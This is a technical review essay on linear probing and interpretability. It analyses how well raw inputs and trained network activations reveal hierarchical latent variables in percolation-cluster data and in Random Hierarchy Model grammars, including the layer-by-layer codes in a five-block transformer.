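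Dividing the MSE in the table by $1-R^2$ gives the variance of the target, which is about 0.97 in the multi-cluster data but only 0.41 in the one-cluster data. The normalisation would give a variance of 1 if every point had its own latents. Points in a single cluster share many latents, so their targets are much more alike.

The probes predict the individual values $z_i$ at every fifth level from 0 to 200. At each of these levels, Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson fitted one probe to all the training points at deeper levels. Each of those points belongs to exactly one latent at the probed level. They left out latents with fewer than 150 points. They computed the MSE on validation points separately for each latent, grouped the latents by figure of merit and plotted each group's median and quartiles. They did this for the raw input, the residual stream and the hidden activations inside each block.

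### Inputs and activations side by side

The paper plots the probe errors and describes the trends in words, so we know the direction of each of the three comparisons but not the exact figures.

Probe error was consistently lower on the activations than on the raw input in both datasets. It was also lower on the hidden activations than on the residual stream.

*Are coarse latents easier than fine ones within one space?* This depends on whether "coarse" means large or close to the root. The error falls approximately as a power law as the figure of merit rises, but it shows no such trend with level. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson conclude that the figure of merit captures a latent's statistical importance better than its level does. In the multi-cluster data, however, the error also drops among latents with the lowest figures of merit. They call this an artefact of removing small clusters, which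 leaves few latents in those groups. The 150-point minimum probably contributes, because it allows low figures of merit only in big clusters. For example, a latent of at least 150 points can have a figure of merit of 2 only if its cluster has at least 5,625 points.

The gain over the input is smaller for coarse latents. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson divide the error on the activations by the error on the input, and this ratio gets closer to 1 as the figure of merit rises. If the activation error falls with size while the ratio rises, the input error must fall even faster, and the difference between the two errors must shrink as well. This led them to hypothesize that the geometry of the inputs may make coarser latents easier to decode.

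Probe errors were very similar in all three blocks, though they may have been slightly lower in the first block on the multi-cluster data. Latents of any particular size did not become easier to read in later blocks. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson also probed for partial sums, which add up the latents from the root down to a given level, and again found no trend across layers. If the network built up the sum by adding the coarse latents in the first block and finer ones later, it should have represented the long partial sums later than the short ones, so it may not organise its computation by level at all.

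### Level says little about size

Cutting a random edge rarely splits a large random tree near the middle. About 37% of the points in such a tree have only one neighbour, so about 37% of cuts remove a single point, as the first split of the six-point cluster did. In about three quarters of cuts, the smaller piece has at most ten points. In a cluster of 200,000 points, the smaller piece gets at least a tenth of the points in only about 0.5% of cuts.

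The top of the one-cluster tree therefore consists mostly of one huge latent that sheds small pieces. We can measure how slowly it breaks up by asking how often two random points belong to different latents at a given level, which, as before, is also the expected variance of the probe's target. The first cut separates two points only if it falls on the path between them, which has about 560 of the graph's 199,999 edges, so the chance is 0.3%. The known limiting shape of large random trees, the Brownian continuum random tree, gives approximate values for the lower levels:

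| Level | Chance that two points have different latents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 1% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 50 | 12% |
| 100 | 22% |
| 200 | 34% |

Even at level 200, the deepest level probed, the largest latent holds on average at least 65% of the remaining points. The levels in this dataset therefore never get far from the root in how finely they divide the points, so it isn't surprising that Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson saw no clear trend in error across levels.

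The error did fall beyond level 100, which they attributed to selection because only the few largest clusters have latents that deep. But the plot's caption refers to the one-cluster data, so either the caption or the explanation seems to be wrong. With one cluster, there are no others to drop out, and random-tree theory predicts that about 90% of points are below level 200. The explanation fits the multi-cluster data much better. There, a cluster of 500 points has an average level of 28, and one of 5,000 points has an average level of 89. As the smaller clusters run out of levels, fewer distinct values remain to predict, so the error falls even if the probe gets no better.

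The 150-point minimum simplifies the upper levels further. When the main latent of the one-cluster data splits, the smaller piece has at least 150 points only about 6.5% of the time. There is a roughly 70% chance that none of the first five splits produces a smaller piece that large, in which case only one latent meets the minimum at level 5 and every point has the same target. The chance of this is still about 50% at level 10. At level 0 it is certain, so the probe's error is zero on any vector.

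Requiring at least 150 points per latent is a sensible precaution against noisy error estimates, but it excludes most of the fine latents. Of the 199,999 latents in the one-cluster tree, only about 13,000 should have that many points. "Fine" in this experiment therefore still means hundreds of points, and the results don't cover the pairs and small groups that make up most of the tree.

### A constant guess also improves with size

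The figure of merit avoids the trouble with levels, but not the trouble with constants. Suppose a probe ignores its input and always predicts the average value at a level. If latent $j$ contains a fraction $q_j$ of the points, its expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(z_j-\sum_i q_i z_i\Big)^2\Big]=1-2q_j+\sum_i q_i^2 .$$

When one latent holds 99% of the points and another holds 1%, the probe's error is 0.0002 for the large latent and 1.96 for the small one. A plot of its error against latent size would slope steeply downwards, even though the probe uses no information about the position of any point.

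The same mechanism could produce the trend in the ratio. Where the constant already removes nearly all the error, neither vector can reduce it much further. Both probes can then end up with similar small errors, which moves their ratio towards 1. Someone who sees only the ratio might conclude that the input geometry reveals large latents, even though neither probe needs the geometry to reach a small error.

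Fitting one probe per level strengthens the effect. Least squares minimises the error summed over points, so a latent with 50,000 points has far more influence on the probe's weights than one with 200. But the plots show a separate score for each latent, and small latents do worse partly because they have little influence on the fit. Weighting every latent equally in the fit would show how much this matters, and so would plotting the constant guess next to the two probes.

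The multi-cluster data offers better evidence because no single latent dominates it. The root has about 80 clusters, each with its own value, so a constant guess is poor even for large latents. The ratio moves towards 1 with latent size in this dataset too, and here the input geometry is a more plausible cause. But the geometry may help only by letting the probe memorise one value per cluster. Near the root, most points belong to one large latent per cluster, so the probe has about 80 main values to match. If the clusters lie far enough apart, even the 100 input coordinates are enough to memorise those values. Further down, there are more latents than the input probe can memorise, so the wider activations have the advantage.

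### What the network had to learn

The network is never given the values $z_i$ during training, only their sums, and the sums don't determine the values. In the six-point cluster, for example, adding 1 to the value of L4 and subtracting 1 from the values of L2 and L3 leaves all six targets unchanged, because every point under L4 is also under either L2 or L3. No amount of training data could determine which set of values is the true one. The network could at best make an educated guess, for example based on the tendency of latents with high values to have points with high targets.

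The positions don't determine the latent tree either. As Brill notes in a comment on the model, many latent trees are consistent with one fixed graph. The five edges of the six-point graph could have appeared in any of 120 orders, and a different order can give different latents. For example, A and C are direct neighbours but belong to different latents at level 2, only because the edge between them appeared late. If the positions reflect only the graph, they don't show that this edge appeared late, so evidence for that has to come from the targets.

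A probe can recover $z_i$ from the activations because, unlike the network, it is given the true values for its training points. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson split their data by point rather than by latent, so the probe can again work as a lookup table. A low error therefore shows that the activations separate the latents, which is roughly what Brill's context features should do.

This kind of separation might not require training. The residual stream begins as a linear copy of the input, and each block adds nonlinear functions of it. As long as these additions don't obscure the copy, a probe on the stream can read everything that a probe on the input can, plus the nonlinear functions. Random weights would supply nonlinear functions too. The hidden activations have a stronger form of the same advantage because they are wider, with 1,024 entries in the one-cluster network and 2,048 in the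 multi-cluster network, so their lower error might reflect width rather than a better representation. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson compare the trained networks with the raw input but not with untrained networks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training from that of the architecture.

It is also unclear how much the results would vary between runs. The paper lists one random seed each for the graphs, the positions and the latent values, and one for the networks. The error bars show the spread between latents within a run. For the largest latents in the one-cluster data, even that spread is based on few examples. Only one latent per level can contain more than half of the points, so there are at most 41 such latents across all the levels probed, and they are nested inside one another. Redrawing their values would be easy and could noticeably change the plotted results for the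 largest latents.

Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson describe the probing experiments as correlational and as a proof of concept for using percolation data to test interpretability methods. They say that testing specific hypotheses about the network would require causal interventions. They also note that the data has no part-whole relations among its input features and covers only vectors with numerical targets, not tokens or classes. Their suggestions for further work include checking whether sparse autoencoders trained on these networks show the same faults as on language models, such as feature splitting. Principles of Intelligence's *Introducing PIRAMID* describes the larger aim as a public benchmark within the next year, on which researchers could compare an interpretability tool's findings with known latents.

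## When do the raw inputs already reveal coarse variables?

Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson suspected that the geometry of their inputs already reveals the coarse latents. Simple estimates suggest that this is right for large latents. But for the Random Hierarchy Model (RHM), the same kind of estimate suggests that a linear probe on the tokens would recover about a quarter of the variance of the finest hidden symbols and almost none of the variance of the coarse ones.

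Both answers follow from the fact that a linear probe can only use averages. If a latent $Z$ takes the value $a$ with probability $p_a$, the covariance between the input $x$ and an indicator for that value is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,\mathbf 1[Z=a]) = p_a\left(\mathbb E[x\mid Z=a]-\mathbb E[x]\right).$$

Least squares depends on the latent only through these covariances. If the average input is the same for every value of the latent, the best weights are all zero and so is $R^2$, no matter how strongly the latent affects the input in other ways. This happened with exclusive-or, where each bit averages one half whether $z$ is 0 or 1. If the averages differ, $R^2$ depends on how far apart they are relative to the other variation in the same directions.

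### How a random walk exposes large splits

In the percolation data, each edge of a cluster's graph adds a random step to the position. The papers on the model don't cover what this implies for linear probes, so the argument below is our own. It gives rough sizes and doesn't replace a simulation.

Write $u_e$ for the step along edge $e$ and $x_0$ for the position of the starting point. Let $c_e(i)$ be 1 if the path from the start to point $i$ crosses edge $e$, and 0 otherwise. Then

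$$x_i = x_0+\sum_e c_e(i)\,u_e .$$

The latent values have the same form. Take the six-point cluster again, with its edges D–C, C–A, A–E, E–B and E–F, and let the walk start at D. At level 3 the latents are D, C, {A, E} and B, since F dropped out at level 1. The value at level 3 is therefore

$$z_D + c_{DC}\,(z_C-z_D)+c_{CA}\,(z_{L1}-z_C)+c_{EB}\,(z_B-z_{L1}).$$

The sum simplifies to $z_B$ for B, whose path crosses all three of these edges, and to $z_{L1}$ for E. This holds at any level of any cluster, because the value changes only where the path crosses an edge that the latent tree has already cut.

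Both the positions and the latent values are weighted sums of the same edge indicators. If there are at least as many dimensions as edges, the steps are almost certainly linearly independent. A probe can then recover every indicator from the position, so the raw input scores 1 at every level. The six-point cluster easily meets this condition in 100 dimensions, but a cluster of 200,000 points has about 2,000 edges per dimension, so its indicators interfere with one another and only some can be read.

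Suppose a share $p$ of the points lies beyond an edge. The variance of its indicator is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even split and 0.00075 for a branch of 150 points out of 200,000. Now point a probe along $u_e$. It picks up $c_e$, but also a little of every other edge, because random steps in 100 dimensions are only nearly perpendicular. The variances of all the indicators add up to a total $T$, which is half the average number of edges between two points, or about 280 here. This total is spread over $d=100$ dimensions, so the probe scores roughly

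$$R^2\approx\frac{p(1-p)}{p(1-p)+T/d}.$$

Even for a perfectly even split, this is only $0.25/(0.25+2.8)\approx 0.08$.

Least squares can do much better for large splits, because many of their edges follow one another along a path and divide the points almost identically. A cluster of this size has nearly a thousand edges with at least a tenth of the points on each side. If the probe adds up the steps of $r$ consecutive edges that divide the points this similarly, the variance of the signal grows by a factor of $r^2$ and that of the interference only by a factor of $r$, so the interference term in the formula becomes $T/(rd)$. With 50 edges, the score for an even split rises to about 0.82, minus a small loss from the points that branch off along the path.

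Small branches don't have long runs. Distances in these trees grow as the square root of the number of points, so a branch with $pn$ of the $n$ points has a run of about $\sqrt{pn}$ edges. Since $T$ is proportional to $\sqrt n$, the ratio of signal to interference is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{p\,\sqrt{pn}\;d}{\sqrt n}=d\,p^{3/2}.$$

It equals 1 when $p=d^{-2/3}$, or about 5% of the cluster for $d=100$. A full least-squares fit should reach somewhat smaller branches, because it can also subtract the interference from the larger splits. But 100 coordinates can't separate many more than 100 pieces, so the fit probably fails for branches below about 1% of the cluster. In a cluster of 200,000 points, the limit should therefore be between 2,000 and 9,000 points.

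These estimates support the hypothesis for latents that are large, but not for those that are merely close to the root. The first cut in a big cluster usually removes only a handful of points, so the split between levels 0 and 1 can't usually be seen in the input.

This argument is easy to test because, as Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson note, the dimension of the data space can be set to any value. Increasing it from 100 to 1,000 should lower the 5% figure to 1%, and decreasing it to 10 should raise the figure to about 20%. If the raw-input scores didn't change this way, the argument would be wrong.

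### The Random Hierarchy Model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* introduced the RHM as a classification task in which the root of the tree is the class label. Each symbol has $m$ rules, and each rule replaces it with a tuple of $s$ symbols from the next level. After $L$ rounds, the input has $s^L$ tokens. The number of classes can differ from the number of symbols at the other levels, but using $v$ for both is simplest.

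The rules are drawn at random once and then kept fixed. Each input starts from a random root, and every symbol is expanded using one of its $m$ rules, chosen with equal probability. Tuples with the same parent are called *synonyms*. No tuple can have two parents, so anyone who knows the rules can recover the root from the tokens with certainty. This also requires $m\le v^{s-1}$, because the $vm$ tuples in use must be distinct and only $v^s$ are possible.

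In this notation, Cagnetta and Acevedo's grammar has $v=32$, $m=8$, $s=2$ and $L=5$. Each level uses 256 of the 1,024 possible pairs, and the grammar can generate $32\cdot 8^{31}$, or about $3\times10^{29}$, different sentences.

How much of a parent can a linear probe recover from its own tokens? The exact average over random rules is easy to find, although the papers don't state it. The $vm$ tuples are about equally common, and a function that averages zero over them has $vm-1$ degrees of freedom. A weighted sum of one-hot tokens can use at most $s(v-1)$ of these. Because the rules assign tuples to parents at random, a parent's indicator is equally likely to point in any of the available directions, so the expected fraction of its variance that the probe can reach is

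$$R^2_1=\frac{s(v-1)}{vm-1}\approx\frac{s}{m}.$$

The smallest grammar confirms the formula. It has two symbols and two rules per symbol, each producing a pair of tokens, and the formula gives 2/3. If we ignore the parents' names, there are only three ways to divide the pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) equally between two parents. The parent copies the first token in one and the second token in another, and the probe scores 1 in both. In the third, the parent is the exclusive-or of the tokens and the probe scores 0. The average is 2/3.

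For Cagnetta and Acevedo's grammar, the formula gives 0.24 (62/255) from both tokens and 0.12 from one. This fits the 11–23% leak from children to parent.

### How the signal fades with each step

A grandparent affects a token only through the parent between them. The grandparent can choose among $m$ rules, each of which may put a different parent above the token, and each parent has $m$ rules of its own. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* makes a counting argument along these lines. With $m=8$, there are $8^5=32{,}768$ equally likely sequences of choices from the root to a token five steps below. They end in only 32 symbols, so each symbol results from about 1,024 sequences. If the sequences behave like independent draws, this number varies by about $\sqrt{1024}=32$ from one root symbol to another, so changing the root makes a given symbol only about 3% more or less common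 at that position.

More generally, each step down the tree divides the squared correlation by about $m$. Cagnetta and Acevedo credit this result to *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026). They also use it to predict the typical correlation between two tokens, which depends on how far up the tree their common ancestor is. When they computed the correlations exactly from the rules of their grammar, the typical size at each level was between 0.9 and 2.3 times the prediction. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) finds the same rate for the correlation between the root and whole groups of tokens. The variance of that correlation scales as $1/(v^3m^{L+1})$, so it falls by a factor of $m$ with each added level.

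The number of tokens under a latent, meanwhile, grows by a factor of $s$ per step. If each token contributes separately, a latent $h$ steps above the tokens has a score of about

$$R^2_h\approx\left(\frac{s}{m}\right)^h .$$

This last step is our own and doesn't account for most of the correlation between tokens. The table below uses a factor of 62/255 per step, which is slightly more accurate than 1/4.

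| Level | Steps above tokens | Tokens below | Squared correlation per token | Score of linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.015 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 0.0018 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 0.00022 | 0.0035 |
| 0 | 5 | 32 | 0.000027 | 0.0008 |

Siblings are correlated, so the probe can also use tokens outside a latent's own stretch. In this grammar, one sibling predicts about 10% of the other's variance, so the neighbouring stretch raises every score except the root's by roughly a tenth. The correlation between siblings is proportional to $1-m/v$ and is zero if every pair is grammatical.

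An actual experiment would have trouble detecting the signals in the last two rows. A probe on all 32 tokens has 992 free weights for each value of the latent. If a researcher fits it on 262,144 sentences, the number Cagnetta and Acevedo use for their regressions, estimation noise adds about 0.4% to the held-out error. This is more than the signal at the root and about as much as the signal at level 1. The measured score for the root would probably be slightly negative, because the sample is too small to exploit the linear information that the tokens carry about it.

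The RHM also makes the probe's task easier because every latent always covers the same positions. Parley and colleagues study a version in which a symbol can produce either two or three others. A sentence with $L$ levels then has between $2^L$ and $3^L$ tokens, and where a latent's span starts depends on the lengths of the spans before it. A linear probe with one weight for each token at each position would have to use the same weight even when the token plays different roles in different sentences. We expect this to lower the probe's scores further, especially for latents far from the start of the sentence, but Parley and colleagues study how much data it takes to learn the root and don't measure how well a linear probe reads it from the tokens.

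### More positions than rules

The estimate $(s/m)^h$ shrinks with $h$ only if $s$ is smaller than $m$. If $s$ is larger, each step up adds tokens faster than the correlation decays.

Probability theorists know a similar condition from *broadcasting on trees*. In this problem, a symbol starts at the root, and each node passes its symbol on to $b$ children through the same noisy channel. The question is whether the symbols far down the tree still reveal the root. If $\lambda$ is the second-largest eigenvalue (in absolute value) of the channel's transition matrix, the *Kesten–Stigum threshold* is

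$$b\lambda^2=1.$$

Elchanan Mossel and Yuval Peres, in *Information Flow on Trees* (2003), considered an observer who only counts how often each symbol occurs at a distant level of the tree. Above the threshold, these counts keep some information about the root however deep the level is, but below it that information approaches zero as the depth increases.

In the RHM, $b$ equals $s$. A large random transition matrix whose centred rows have squared length $1/m$ has a $\lambda^2$ of about $1/m$, so the threshold falls at $s=m$. This is a correspondence rather than a direct application of the theorem, because the RHM uses different rules at each level, its siblings aren't independent given their parent, and a probe can weight each position separately instead of just counting.

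These differences matter above the threshold, where the RHM behaves more simply than a noisy channel. Suppose there are 32 symbols, and each has three rules that produce groups of four. There are then 96 grammatical groups, while the one-hot tokens of a group have $4\cdot 31=124$ independent dimensions. The 96 vectors will almost always be linearly independent, so a linear probe can map each group to any output, including its exact parent. The parents' one-hot vectors are therefore weighted sums of the tokens, the grandparents' are weighted sums of the parents', and so on up to the root. Given enough data, a probe on the raw input scores 1 at every level, so a probe on a network's activations can't do better.

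Below the threshold, the tokens of an RHM sentence still determine the root, even though a linear probe can hardly detect it. Mossel and Peres also give examples in which the full arrangement of symbols retains information about the root but the symbol counts don't. Any grammar that expands symbols into pairs, with three or more rules per symbol, is below the threshold. A nonlinear network has the most room in this regime to make the coarse latents easier to read linearly.

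### Rules that leave no linear trace

The scores above are averages over random rules. Particular rules can do much worse. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* describes a variant of the RHM called the *Homogeneous Features Model*, in which every symbol appears equally often at each position of each parent's tuples. With three symbols and three rules each, the assignment of pairs to parents P, Q and R could be:

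| First token | Second token 1 | Second token 2 | Second token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Q | R |
| 2 | Q | R | P |
| 3 | R | P | Q |

Each parent appears once in every row and every column, so one token leaves all three parents equally likely, but the two tokens together determine the parent. Since the average one-hot input is the same for P, Q and R, the linear score is exactly 0. Rules chosen at random, with the same numbers of symbols and rules, would score 0.5 on average.

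The zero also holds at every higher level. A grandparent may produce some parents more often than others, but all parents produce each token equally often, so the token frequencies can't depend on the grandparent either. With two symbols and two rules per symbol, the model becomes the *parity* problem, in which the root encodes whether the number of ones in the input is odd or even. The exclusive-or example is parity with two bits.

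Without these correlations, the input score is as low as it can be, so the network has the most room to improve on it, but only if it can learn the task. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* trained deep convolutional networks on data of this kind. Their test error stayed close to that of random guessing even after they had trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs, particularly with more than two symbols. The weak correlations that a linear probe can barely use seem to get training started. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* gives a theoretical reason. Its proof that a deep network can learn hierarchical data layer by layer relies on the output being correlated with the lower-level parts, so that the first layer can learn something before the later layers have learned anything.

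The ordinary RHM has such correlations, but detecting them takes a lot of data. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* compares the spread of the correlations between root and token groups with the sampling noise, which scales as $1/(v^2mP)$ for $P$ examples. The two are equal at $P=vm^L$, which is about a million sentences if the target is the root of Cagnetta and Acevedo's grammar. A coarse latent with a raw-input score of 0.0008 is thus a better candidate for a large gain than one with a score of exactly 0.

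### The property that decides

Either type of tree, taxonomic or compositional, can make coarse latents visible in the input or hide them. In the two main cases, the taxonomic tree favours coarse latents and the compositional tree favours fine ones. But the compositional grammar with groups of four exposes every level, and a taxonomic tree can hide its coarse latents. Suppose each animal record in the earlier example contained two bits whose exclusive-or is 1 for birds and 0 for fish, while each bit on its own is a fair coin flip. The tree would be unchanged, but a linear probe on those bits could not tell birds from fish.

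Similar inputs usually have similar latents in the percolation data, but often don't in the RHM. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* points out that changing a single token can change the class. If a five-level grammar has 32 symbols and every pair is grammatical, a random change to one of the 32 tokens changes the root about 86% of the time. Even when similar inputs do have similar latents, a linear probe may not be able to read the latents from the inputs. On a chessboard, two points that are very close together nearly always lie on the same colour, yet the black squares and the white squares have the same average position.

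How well the raw inputs reveal a coarse latent depends on how much the average input shifts when the latent changes, compared with the other variation in the same directions. In the percolation data, a large split moves a large share of the points by the same vector, and nothing further down the tree undoes this shift. In the RHM, a coarse latent only influences which symbols appear one level down, and the random choice of rules averages out most of its effect on the tokens.

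A direct effect on the tokens can be weak and still make a big difference. Suppose the root of the five-level grammar also made some tokens slightly more common throughout the sentence, as a topic might do in a text, so that each token on its own explained 1% of the root's variance. If the tokens were otherwise unrelated, the 32 of them together would explain

$$\frac{32\cdot 0.01}{1+31\cdot 0.01}\approx 0.24 .$$

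The root's score would rise from 0.0008 to roughly match that of the finest hidden symbols, even though the tree and its rules would not change. To predict which levels can be read linearly from the input, a researcher can therefore start by averaging the inputs for each value of a latent and checking how far apart the averages are.

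## What do networks trained on grammar-like data make readable, and in which layer?

A linear probe on the tokens of a Random Hierarchy Model sentence recovers almost nothing about the coarse symbols. Transformers trained to predict tokens from such data compute most of these symbols, about one level of the tree per layer. But the symbols closest to the root are only weakly represented in the activations, probably because they hardly help to predict the next token.

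### Why a parent symbol helps to predict tokens

In the grammar of Cagnetta and Acevedo, each of the 256 grammatical pairs of tokens is one of eight ways to expand a parent symbol. The choice among the eight is random and independent of everything else in the sentence. Someone who knows the parent therefore learns nothing more about the rest of the sentence from seeing which pair it produced. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, build a theory of learning on this fact. If the pair $T=\nu$ has the parent $X=\mu$, then for any symbol $Z$ outside the pair

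$$P(Z=z\mid T=\nu)=P(Z=z\mid X=\mu).$$

A network that predicts from pairs of tokens has to learn 256 sets of predictions. If it first converts each pair into its parent symbol, it has to learn only 32, with eight times as many examples of each. The reduction grows quickly with the length of the group. The grammar allows $32\cdot 8^3=16{,}384$ different groups of four tokens that descend from a single symbol, and about 67 million groups of eight, but each group still reduces to one of 32 symbols.

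Nobody tells the network which pairs share a parent, but it can find out, because such pairs occur in the same surroundings equally often. Korchinski and colleagues prove that an algorithm can recover every level below the root by grouping tuples with similar surroundings, replacing each group with a new symbol and repeating. Token prediction gets harder with each level, since the network has to detect ever weaker correlations between a coarse symbol and a single token. To learn the symbols $\ell$ steps above the tokens, it needs roughly

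$$P_\ell\approx v\,m^{\ell+2}$$

sentences. For Cagnetta and Acevedo's grammar, this is about 16,000 sentences for the symbols above pairs and 8.4 million for the symbols above 16 tokens.

We can also use the symbols to work out how much a network has to remember. After 20 tokens, the symbol above tokens 1–16 and the symbol above tokens 17–20 together contain everything relevant to the rest of the sentence. At any position, the number of tokens read so far can be written as a sum of distinct powers of two, and each term is the number of tokens under one symbol. After 31 tokens the sum is 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1, so five symbols can replace the whole context.

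### How layers stack the same step

In a transformer block, *attention* copies information between positions, and a small feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. The first block can copy token 1 to position 2, where the feedforward network maps tokens 1 and 2 to their parent. The next block can copy that parent to position 4, where the first block has already put the parent of tokens 3 and 4, and map the two parents to the symbol above them. Each block repeats the same operation one level up, over twice the distance. In GPT-style transformers, a position receives no information from later positions, so a complete symbol can appear no earlier than the last token of its span.

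Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, prove that a transformer can work this way. For a grammar with $d$ levels of rules, they construct a network of $d$ transformer blocks followed by $5d+7$ feedforward layers. In each block, attention heads select the right positions, and the feedforward network acts as a lookup table of the rules, writing the parent symbol into an unused coordinate of the vector. Residual connections preserve the symbols from lower levels. The number of blocks therefore grows with the grammar's depth rather than the sentence's length, which can be exponentially larger.

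The proof gives each level one coordinate per tree shape, and the value of the coordinate identifies the symbol. Whether this counts as linearly readable depends on the score. A linear classifier can tell 32 distinct points on a line apart perfectly. The $R^2$ for one-hot latents, however, could be at most 1/31, or about 3%, because 32 equally common symbols vary in 31 dimensions and the code uses only one. (Nandakumar and colleagues also describe the code as separate indicator neurons for separate symbols, which would score well on both measures.)

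The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Its attention depends only on position, and it needs a separate head for every possible tree shape. This works for the RHM, which has one shape, but natural language has a great many. The construction also leaves out *superposition*, where a network stores more features than its vectors have dimensions.

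Earlier, in 2023, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained GPT-2-style transformers on artificial grammars with sentences of up to 729 tokens. According to Nandakumar and colleagues, linear probes recovered the hidden symbols from the final layers, and some attention heads connected the boundaries of grammatical units, as a bottom-up parser would. The hidden states encoded each symbol at the boundary of its span, which fits the argument about positions above. These accounts of the probes include no comparison with an untrained network or with the raw tokens, so they don't establish how much of the readability came from training.

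In *How transformers learn structured data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) gave their transformers as many layers as the generating tree had levels. The attention maps were compatible with *belief propagation*, an exact algorithm that passes probabilities up and down a tree, and probing experiments supported this interpretation. Zhou, Wang and Yang examined next-token prediction on fixed trees in *How transformers represent hierarchies* (2026). Cagnetta and Acevedo cite both papers as evidence that networks infer latents one after another, over the course of training and across layers.

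### The codes in five layers

Cagnetta and Acevedo trained a GPT-2-style transformer with five blocks and 768-entry vectors on their five-level grammar. The training set contained about 268 million sentences, 32 times the estimated number needed for the coarsest learnable symbols. By the end of training, the network's loss was within 0.007 nats of the theoretical optimum at every position. (A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms.) All the results come from one grammar and one training run.

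The reversed regression described earlier shows what each activation vector encodes by predicting the vector from all 63 nodes at once. It assigns a vector to each of a node's 32 values. Together, these vectors are the node's *code*, and the code's strength is the share of the activation's variance that it explains. Strength is not a probe score, and a weak code can still be easy to read. For each level, the table shows the strength of the strongest code for any latent at any position. A dash means the code is negligible.

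| Layer | Level 4 (2 tokens) | Level 3 (4 tokens) | Level 2 (8 tokens) | Level 1 (16 tokens) | Level 0 (32 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | 99% | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 100% | 99% | 3% | – | – |
| 3 | 100% | 99% | 90% | 12% | – |
| 4 | 100% | 99% | 83% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% | 84% | 32% | 2.2% |

Layer 0 is the embedding, which contains only the current token and its position. In layer 1, the vectors at odd positions still mainly encode the current token, while those at even positions encode the parent of the pair that just ended. This parent accounts for 97–99% of the variance at positions 2, 6, 10 and so on.

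Layer 2 adds the symbols that each cover four tokens. They account for 98–99% of the variance at positions 4, 12, 20 and 28. Their share drops to 70–79% at positions 8, 16 and 24, where an eight-token span also ends and several symbols from inside that span remain. Layer 3 encodes the symbols that each cover eight tokens, which account for 83% of the variance at position 8 and 90% at position 24. Through layer 3, the network closely follows the scheme of one level per layer.

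A symbol's code also persists after the position where it first appears, because predicting later tokens still requires it. In layer 3, the symbol above tokens 1–4 accounts for 99% of the variance at position 4, then 70%, 36% and 16% at the next three positions. At position 8, the symbol's parent is complete and replaces it as the main source of variance. A probe for that symbol would therefore receive very different vectors at positions 4 and 8 of the same layer, so any report of the best layer for a latent in a transformer must also give the position.

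The scheme fails at level 1. The symbol above tokens 1–16 should be the main source of variance in layer 4 at position 16, but its code explains only 7.5% of it. Finer symbols from the second half of the span explain much of the rest. Layer 3 already has partial codes for the level-1 symbol at positions 12–15, before its span has ended, so the network computes this symbol over several layers.

In layer 5, the vectors increasingly encode predictions. At position 30, the upcoming pair accounts for 51% of the variance and the pair that just ended for 8%. At position 31, symbols from earlier spans account for 28%, 7.4% and 2.6% of the variance in layer 3, but only 2.2%, 0.5% and 0.2% in layer 5. Late layers are therefore a poor place to look for strong codes of past structure, although completed symbols still dominate at a few positions.

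Much of the activity in layer 5 can't be attributed to individual symbols. Even the best sum of separate codes for each symbol leaves more than 30% of the variance unexplained at two thirds of the positions in that layer, compared with at most about 2% in layer 1. This makes sense for a network that has to combine several symbols into one prediction.

### Why the coarsest symbols leave weak traces

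Suppose the network has read 31 tokens and has to predict the last one. How much does each of the five remembered symbols help? The answer comes from counting the tokens that are still possible. Jack Parley, in *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models*, uses such a count for grammars that expand symbols into triples. For pairs it becomes

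$$N_h=1+(v-1)\,\frac{m\,N_{h-1}-1}{v^2-1},\qquad N_0=v,$$

where $N_h$ is the expected number of candidates for someone who uses the rules of the last $h$ levels. If $N_{h-1}$ parents are possible, they have $mN_{h-1}$ expansions between them. One of these is the true one, and each of the others fits the known sibling only by chance. With $v=32$ and $m=8$, the numbers are:

| Symbol added to the context | Candidates for the last token |
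|---|---|
| None | 32 |
| Token 31 | 8.7 |
| Symbol above tokens 29–30 | 3.1 |
| Symbol above tokens 25–28 | 1.7 |
| Symbol above tokens 17–24 | 1.4 |
| Symbol above tokens 1–16 | 1.3 |

The previous token rules out about 23 candidates, while the symbol that summarises the first half of the sentence rules out less than a tenth of one. Training on token prediction therefore puts little pressure on a network to use much of its activation to represent that symbol.

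*Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2023) found a similar result in transformers trained to fill in hidden tokens that described composite objects, which were made of smaller objects. The networks formed a representation of a composite object only where the smaller objects didn't contain enough information to infer the missing tokens.

The code strengths may understate how much information the network holds. We estimate that ignoring the first half of the sentence would raise the loss on the last token by about 0.05 nats. Cagnetta and Acevedo's network comes within 0.007 nats of the optimum, so it must use the first half to predict that token. Yet the code for the symbol above tokens 1–16 explains at most about 0.1% of the variance at position 31 in the later layers. The network may store this information in combinations of symbols, which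 a regression on separate symbols cannot detect.

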